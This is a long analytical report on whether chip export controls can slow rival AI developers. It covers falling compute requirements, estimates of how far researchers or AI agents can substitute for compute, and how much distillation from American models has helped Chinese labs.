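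Errors in the compute estimates make this worse. Many companies don't publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they guess too low for a new model, it appears to set a record and makes the line steeper. If they guess too high, the analysis usually excludes the model.

Distilled models cause a different problem, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the new model but not the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. That series ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model that also served as its teacher. Someone without the larger model or its outputs could not have built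 Minitron with the compute recorded for it.

Distilled models are hard to exclude because companies often don't disclose how they trained a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves the known ones out of its main analysis. Adding them changed the estimated fall in compute only from 6-fold to 5-fold a year, so those models at least don't explain the rapid fall.

Developers may also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks without making them much better at other work. The same researchers tested this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with benchmarks those companies had ignored. Models looked 0.12 capability units better on the published ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. For comparison, frontier progress was 0.55 units a year. The test used only 19 benchmarks and did not measure performance on real work. Ho thinks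 tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of high estimates.

### Catching up is easier than moving the frontier

The fixed-level method measures catch-up progress, which is easier to achieve than progress at the frontier because a follower can learn from the leader. Frontier progress is how much better the best models would become if developers improved their software but used no more compute. It is harder to measure, because researchers could observe it directly only if frontier developers kept their compute constant for years, and those developers have instead increased it.

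Tadepalli calculates from the *Rosetta Stone* results that software contributed 0.30 capability units a year to past progress at the frontier, and compute contributed 0.27. On these figures, if compute had stayed constant and software had improved just as fast, the frontier would have advanced at a little more than half its actual speed. But software might have improved more slowly, since developers also need compute to find and test improvements.

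Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher in log-odds, the scale on which they analysed test scores. Extra compute added 2.9 to this gap, shared software progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which lowered the gap by 1.3.

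This result depends on an outside estimate, which may be far too high, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published a year after GPT-4.5's release, says only that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26. If the true figure is ten times lower, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without such outside estimates and still found that compute explained most of the progress at the frontier.

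They also left out reasoning models, where software made the biggest difference at the frontier in 2025. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference equal to about a year of normal frontier progress. Yet Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. So frontier developers can sometimes make large gains without more training compute, although one change of method is little evidence of how often they can.

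Below the frontier, software matters a great deal. Industry-wide progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall in required compute that ended with Minitron. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was 8,000-fold. The access effect that Pilz and colleagues described has therefore been large in practice.

### How long a compute shortage lasts

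If the compute needed for a capability falls by the same factor every year, the delay for a follower without enough compute is:

t = ln(gap) / ln(annual rate)

The gap is the compute the capability requires today divided by the compute the follower has. If the gap is 10 and the required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, t is ln(10)/ln(3) = 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1 years.

| Annual fall in the compute needed | Threefold shortage | Tenfold shortage | Hundredfold shortage |
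|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Ho's 80 percent interval for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, so a tenfold shortage of compute could mean a delay of between seven months and more than three years. A government deciding whether a chip control will last long enough for it to prepare a defence would want a much narrower range.

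The formula assumes that the follower gets the leader's methods immediately. If every improvement reaches the follower six months late, its delay is six months longer. If some methods never reach it, the compute it needs falls more slowly. For example, a follower that received only the shared half of the progress behind Minitron would wait about twice as long as the formula gives, unless it could invent replacements for the rest.

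The table also assumes that software helps equally at every scale. The observed rates come from years when leading developers kept increasing their compute, and in training experiments some of the most important software improvements helped much less at low compute. If the measured rate is 3-fold a year but the true rate for a follower with a small budget is 2-fold, a tenfold compute shortage lasts 3.3 years instead of 2.1.

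The rate may also not be constant. In price data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running a model fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores on a graduate-level science test and 1.7-fold a year at the lowest. If the training compute needed for a capability behaves similarly, and falls fastest soon after a leader first reaches that capability, a follower would overcome a small compute shortage sooner than the table suggests and a large one later than it suggests.

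Finally, the formula treats the follower's compute as fixed. If software progress is threefold a year, a follower that could double its compute every year would make up a tenfold shortage in 1.3 years instead of 2.1. The leader's compute also matters if the follower wants to match the leader's newest models and not just today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a follower that is tenfold short today and gets no more chips would be 250-fold short in two years. Even if software progress were tenfold a year, the follower's delay in matching the leader's newest model would grow from one year to 2.4 years. If both have the same software, the follower can keep that delay from growing only if its compute grows as fast as the leader's.

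## Economic estimates: can researchers replace computing power in AI research?

A follower that gets every new method from the leader only has to wait for the compute requirement to fall. If it has to invent or reproduce some of those methods, it also needs researchers and compute for experiments, and chip controls restrict only the compute. A country with many engineers and few chips can keep improving its software if extra researchers can make up for missing experiments; otherwise, the chip shortage slows that progress too.

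### What AI companies bought as computing got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers substitute for compute from what AI companies bought. They model improvement in the quality of a company's algorithms, A, as:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F is a CES function of research compute, K, and researchers' labour, L. θ is a productivity constant, φ measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

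They estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution in F, from prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost hires people and rents chips until an extra dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research. With a CES function, this implies:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. With a σ of 1, the company doubles its compute per employee, and the shares of its budget that go to compute and wages don't change. With a σ of 2, it buys four times as much compute per employee, and with a σ of 0.5, only 1.4 times as much.

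The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee rose by more than the change in prices, which gives a σ of 2.58. If compute and labour had equal weight, a company that lost nine tenths of its research compute could do as much research as before with about 2.5 times as many researchers.

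In a second version of the estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They did this because researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the ones they want to improve, and those models have been growing. The number of experiments is the company's research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, a company that could run only a tenth as many experiments would get a tenth as much research done, however many people it hired.

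| Input combined with labour | Its price relative to wages | Estimated σ | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | fell | 2.58 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
| Near-frontier experiments | rose | −0.10 | −0.9 to 0.7 |

The ranges include Whitfill and Wu's own uncertainty about the data. Neither includes 1, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

### Why the choice of input decides the answer

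In both versions, the purchases are the same, and staff make up a shrinking share of research spending. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling, so companies were shifting their spending towards the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies were therefore spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

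Whitfill and Wu see one reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. However, the way they constructed the data weakens this test. They had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so errors in measuring training compute tend to push the estimate of σ down.

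The assumed ratio of experimental to training compute may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent, which would make the ratio nine instead of one third. The error would affect only the constant in the equation if the true ratio stayed the same over the decade, but both estimates of σ could be wrong if it changed.

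The first version has a different weakness. The regression treats chip purchases as a response to price, even those companies made because bigger models worked better and investors were willing to fund them. The other data are rough too. The headcounts don't separate researchers from product and operations staff, many of the wages come from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company used. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

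Commenters on an earlier version raised two further doubts. One was that the model treats all labour as the same, so the data can't show whether much faster or more talented researchers would substitute for compute better than a larger number of ordinary ones. The other was that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. A company loses this benefit if it uses the saved compute to train more capable models, because it then needs more demanding experiments.

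The two versions also imply different effects from a chip shortage. Suppose an embargo cuts both a company's research compute and its training compute to a tenth. In the first version, the company has a tenth of one research input. In the second, its experiments shrink along with its models, so it can run as many as before and its algorithms improve at the same rate. The very low σ hurts a company only if it tries to keep its models the same size, with fewer chips for research. But a company that accepts smaller models may miss methods that are useful only at larger scales.

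### Estimates from budget shares

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) assume that σ is 1 instead of estimating it. Under that assumption, each input's exponent in the production function equals its share of spending. American statistics show that research and development organisations spend about 80 percent of the value they add on staff, so the paper gives labour an exponent of 0.80 and computing 0.20. These exponents fit one long-run pattern well, in which computing resources doubled about every two years while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten.

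With those exponents, a tenfold cut in compute lowers research output by 37 percent, and a company could make up the loss with 1.8 times as many researchers. But AI companies divide their spending differently from the average research organisation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two thirds, replacing nine tenths of it would take 100 times as many researchers. So even if σ is 1, the number of researchers needed depends heavily on compute's share of spending.

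Douglas and Verstyuk's model also fits the data less well for machine-learning benchmarks, the output that matters here. Their index of these benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers or patents. They suggest this may be because AI's share of all computing was rising, while their model holds it constant. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from the equivalent of 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

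### How much compute past inventions needed

Another approach is to count the compute researchers used to develop individual innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

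Many of these innovations took very little computing power to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the researchers trained each model on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had about 1 percent of the speed of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Developing such innovations can still require a lot of hardware at once. The researchers who developed ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used hardware about six times as fast as eight H100s.

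Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. Limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

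That conclusion goes further than the count supports. Barnett counts every innovation equally, although some save far more compute than others. He also leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work that showed an invention still helped in large models. Failed experiments matter less to a follower that can use someone else's published answer. A company that has to find its own methods must also run the experiments that fail, because it can't know in advance which ones will.

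The compute used is also growing quickly. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, it rose 2.5-fold a year, or about 100-fold every five years, and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will require 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run, and hardware as fast as about 1,000 H100s.

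Researchers may be using that much compute only because they have it. Barnett points out that researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may have discovered so many scale-dependent algorithms because they expected to train larger models and had little reason to look for other kinds. If compute stayed scarce, companies might find methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

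### When the researchers run on chips

All these estimates count only people as labour, and an export control on chips doesn't stop a company from hiring people. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, and they need chips to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, its coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by someone in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than the human staff. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

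This computing power comes out of the same budget as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips must therefore choose between running more AI researchers and testing their ideas, unless it can rent agents that run on someone else's chips.

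Tadepalli models the labour side of this choice. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research work AI systems do per unit of computing power. When AI learns to do more tasks, a laboratory has to spread the same chips across more work. Only greater efficiency increases the number of AI workers it can run.

Suppose AI can do 80 percent of a laboratory's research tasks, and the laboratory has enough chips to supply ten times as much work as its human staff. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the laboratory can do 9.9 times as much research as its staff could alone. If it lost nine tenths of its chips, its output would fall to 2.0 times what the staff could do alone. The model leaves out experiments, so a laboratory with no AI workers would lose nothing. Automation therefore makes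 research much more vulnerable to a chip shortage, even though the automated laboratory still does more research. AI systems that were ten times as efficient would make up for the missing chips. Hiring could also restore the old output, but the laboratory would need about nine times as many people.

More chips also have diminishing returns. Even with unlimited chips, the same laboratory could do at most about 62 times as much research as its staff could alone, because people would still have to do the remaining fifth of the tasks. A leader with far more chips than its rival therefore gains a great deal from automated research, but less than in proportion to its lead in chips.

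Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself with a fixed number of chips and people. For that to happen, efficiency must at least double each time cumulative research effort doubles, and his central estimate is a 2.1-fold rise. AI must also learn the remaining human tasks quickly enough, which he considers the easier condition. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. If they held for an actor with few chips, its software could still improve ever faster. But the result leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

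Some evidence suggests people will remain useful for finding improvements that AI agents miss. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task where human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on people continued to produce improvements. The agents' results came from a single run. If this pattern holds generally, extra chips for agents would soon stop helping with this kind of work, and an actor with many skilled engineers but few chips would be at less of a disadvantage.

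### How much AI was speeding up research in late 2026

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of this acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

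A doubling without faster growth in training compute doesn't necessarily mean that labour substituted for chips, because the AI labour itself ran on chips, and training compute excludes the computing power that Anthropic used for agents and experiments. The estimate also ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't use it to estimate σ.

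Estimates also differ on how much AI progress accelerates when research labour speeds up. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts the reported gain and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough to double the pace. If progress rises as a power of the speed of labour, Redwood's guess implies an exponent of 0.43 and Anthropic's estimate implies about 0.19. Both are far below the 0.80 that Douglas and Verstyuk assume, and would mean that AI companies depend heavily on something other than labour.

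Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much improvements in AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Even if they take the fourfold gain at face value and spread it over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, they get only 9 percent per point. On these figures, the leading companies still needed more chips or people to keep accelerating, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase.

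OpenAI's data show that researchers readily use any chips they can get. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, when both agents and compute were more plentiful than before. That month, new security rules restricted work on the company's strongest class of models. The chips allocated to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by using other models. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks.

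### Experiments that could measure σ

Companies could measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

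However, doubling compute may be too small a change to give a reliable estimate of σ. With equal weights, twice the compute and the same staff would raise research output by 33 percent if σ were 0.5 and by 46 percent if it were 2. Managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two. With ten times the compute, output would rise 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.3-fold in the second. An experiment meant to inform chip controls should also include a large cut in compute, since a team that has lost nine tenths of its compute may change how it works in ways its manager can't predict.

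## Distillation: using a stronger model's outputs in place of chips

A developer short of chips can also train its model on the answers of a stronger model built by someone with more chips. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026), and American companies made several larger accusations in 2026. If distillation saves enough compute, it could weaken chip controls, because governments can block chip shipments far more easily than they can stop people from saving a model's answers.

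### Why a teacher's answers save compute

In the original technique, from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, rather than only the teacher's final answers. For a language model, these answers are the possible next tokens. If a teacher gives "sofa" 60 percent and "couch" 35 percent, the student learns from one sentence that the two words are nearly interchangeable.

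Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough about these probabilities for a customer to do this. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" to mean training on a stronger model's text. Toner (2026) gave the US Senate a similar definition.

Distillation saves compute because the teacher's owner has already used compute to find the answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. A developer that generates 100 attempts and trains on the one that worked therefore uses 206 operations per parameter for each token of the solution. A developer that gets the solution from a teacher uses only the 6 for training, or about 34 times less.

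*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers also using American models to write practice tasks, remove errors from training data, and grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning. All of this work runs on the teacher model's chips instead of the student's.

### How much compute distillation saves

DistilBERT achieved 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute Google had already used to train BERT, the teacher model. Training both models took about 103 percent as much compute as training BERT alone.

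*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found the same pattern in a systematic comparison. Distillation took more compute than ordinary training to produce a model of the same size and loss if the teacher's training was counted, but often took less if it wasn't. A follower therefore benefits mainly because another company has already paid to train the teacher.

Distillation doesn't always save compute, even when the teacher has already been trained. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained small language models on a collection of books, with teachers of three sizes. The students learned more from the same amount of text, but with two of the three teachers they needed more compute than a student trained without one, because the teacher also had to process the text. A developer that buys answers from another company avoids running the teacher on its own chips.

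Savings are larger for reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A developer can teach this through reinforcement learning or by training on a teacher's worked solutions. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that reinforcement learning from scratch typically took several times as many GPUs and as much training time as distillation, and sometimes tens of times as many.

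In the most widely cited case, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, prepared with its reasoning model R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

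| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. The smallest student model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost most of it on the other two tests. All the students had already been pre-trained before distillation, and Alibaba's pre-training of the Qwen models took far more compute than the distillation did.

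Worked solutions also increase the compute needed to train and run a model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that they are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, so a developer could use the same compute to train a larger model on short answers. The larger model was usually the better choice unless the student had at least 7 billion parameters. When worked solutions made up less than half of the examples, they improved accuracy without increasing the compute needed to run the model.

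In a newer method, the student attempts problems itself and the teacher evaluates each token it writes. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) tried this with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. After an early phase, each training step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student had learned from the teacher to write shorter solutions. The method uses the teacher's token probabilities, so a developer can apply it with a downloadable teacher but not with one that only returns text.

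### What the American companies disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million more in about six weeks (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives the totals in the third column.

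| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | reasoning, coding, tool and computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | coding, tool use |
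| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

The labs are accused of using very different amounts of data, so the accusations are not equally significant. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks DeepSeek used too little to make a noticeable difference to its next model. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together used 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's, and thinks that much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3. At $15 per million tokens, 400 billion would cost only $6 million.

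OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures around the same time. According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from OpenAI's models. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting a model's reasoning, but did not name a company.

On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories in China. Xiaomi was one of the seven, according to WDEZ.

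All the figures come from companies that compete with the accused, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified them. Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese newspaper Global Times asked it to comment on the June accusation, but the newspaper published a rebuttal by Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian calls distillation a standard technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

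Chinese documents provide separate evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it.

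The documents describe small, openly published projects as well as commercial ones, but don't show how much the resulting models improved. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, without telling companies to use American models.

### Can distillation and talent offset a tenfold shortage?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asks whether companies that spend so much less can keep up by using compute more efficiently. Only techniques that help the poorer companies more can narrow the gap, because a technique that helps everyone equally leaves it unchanged.

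Epoch AI doubts that talent makes up for a shortage of chips. Companies short of chips have good researchers and a strong reason to look for savings, and their smaller training runs make it less risky to try an unusual design. But leading companies can test more ideas and pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

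Copying a stronger developer's methods helps more than copying its model's outputs, but leaders benefit from copying too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, scoring 80 against AlphaFold's 90. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders also read their poorer competitors' papers, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to find out what works.

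Distillation helps developers who are behind the leader, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it lets them come close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence for this is weak. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

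A developer that wants only one narrow skill could save much more compute than Epoch AI's several-fold estimate. That estimate may therefore be too reassuring for a government trying to keep a specific dangerous capability out of reach.

### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

An American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

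The timing of releases can't settle whether followers keep up by distilling the leading models. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a steady few months since early 2025. The institute, an advocacy group, thinks distilling each new American model explains the steady lag better than independent innovation does. But followers could also stay a steady few months behind by copying only methods. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes open models closing the gap after each leap partly by reverse-engineering what the leader did.

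Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles. CNAS observes that this could be because coding skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies put more effort into coding, which is useful. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders don't have the model or the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

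*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the effect of distillation is modest. Developers use a stronger model's answers mainly to give a model its first successes on hard problems. After that, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts produces most of the improvement. DeepSeek successfully trained an early version of R1 without any worked solutions, though less efficiently. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could also pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies already do in the United States.

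This argument fits what is publicly known about reasoning models, but the researcher concedes that training without a teacher model takes more compute and money. That matters most to companies that are short of chips.

How much Chinese models owe to American ones also affects what would happen if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) raise this question in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December essay on the forum LessWrong. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and help from American models. If Chinese capability were entirely homegrown, Chinese developers would close a lag of a few months within a few months of an American pause, but if it were entirely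 derived from the United States, their progress would stall soon after the pause began. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is easier to fix than the other channels.

### What this means for chip controls

Anthropic, which supports export controls, concludes from its disclosures that distillation undermines the controls by letting Chinese companies close a gap that the controls are supposed to preserve. It also argues that distillation at scale needs advanced chips, so restricting chips limits distillation too. In its view, people who see rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed are overlooking the contribution of American models.

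Training on the collected answers requires few chips. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 150 to 400 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or around 1 percent of the compute used in V4-Pro's main training run. Much stricter chip controls would hardly affect this step.

Chips matter before and after distillation. A developer first needs a pre-trained model capable enough to learn from the stronger model's answers, and then needs reinforcement learning to go beyond them. Interconnects notes that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which must come from the model being trained, not from the stronger model. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for the whole process of building a competitive model than for distillation alone.

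Access to a model can replace chips. Lambert describes it as one of the few ways for a company that has money but is short of chips to get more compute, and as much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. Export controls on hardware therefore leave a gap if anyone who can pay can still use the models.

A rough calculation shows how both readings can be partly right. Suppose distillation gives a follower a fourfold compute-equivalent gain and the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year.

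| Compute shortage | Delay without distillation | Delay with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

Distillation shortens the delay by about 15 months in both cases. That makes a tenfold shortage much less of an obstacle, but worsening the shortage still adds two years to the delay. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the data used to measure the fall in compute requirements already include some distilled models. A severe shortage would also force the developer to train a small student model, which learns less from its teacher.

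### Overtaking the teacher

The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

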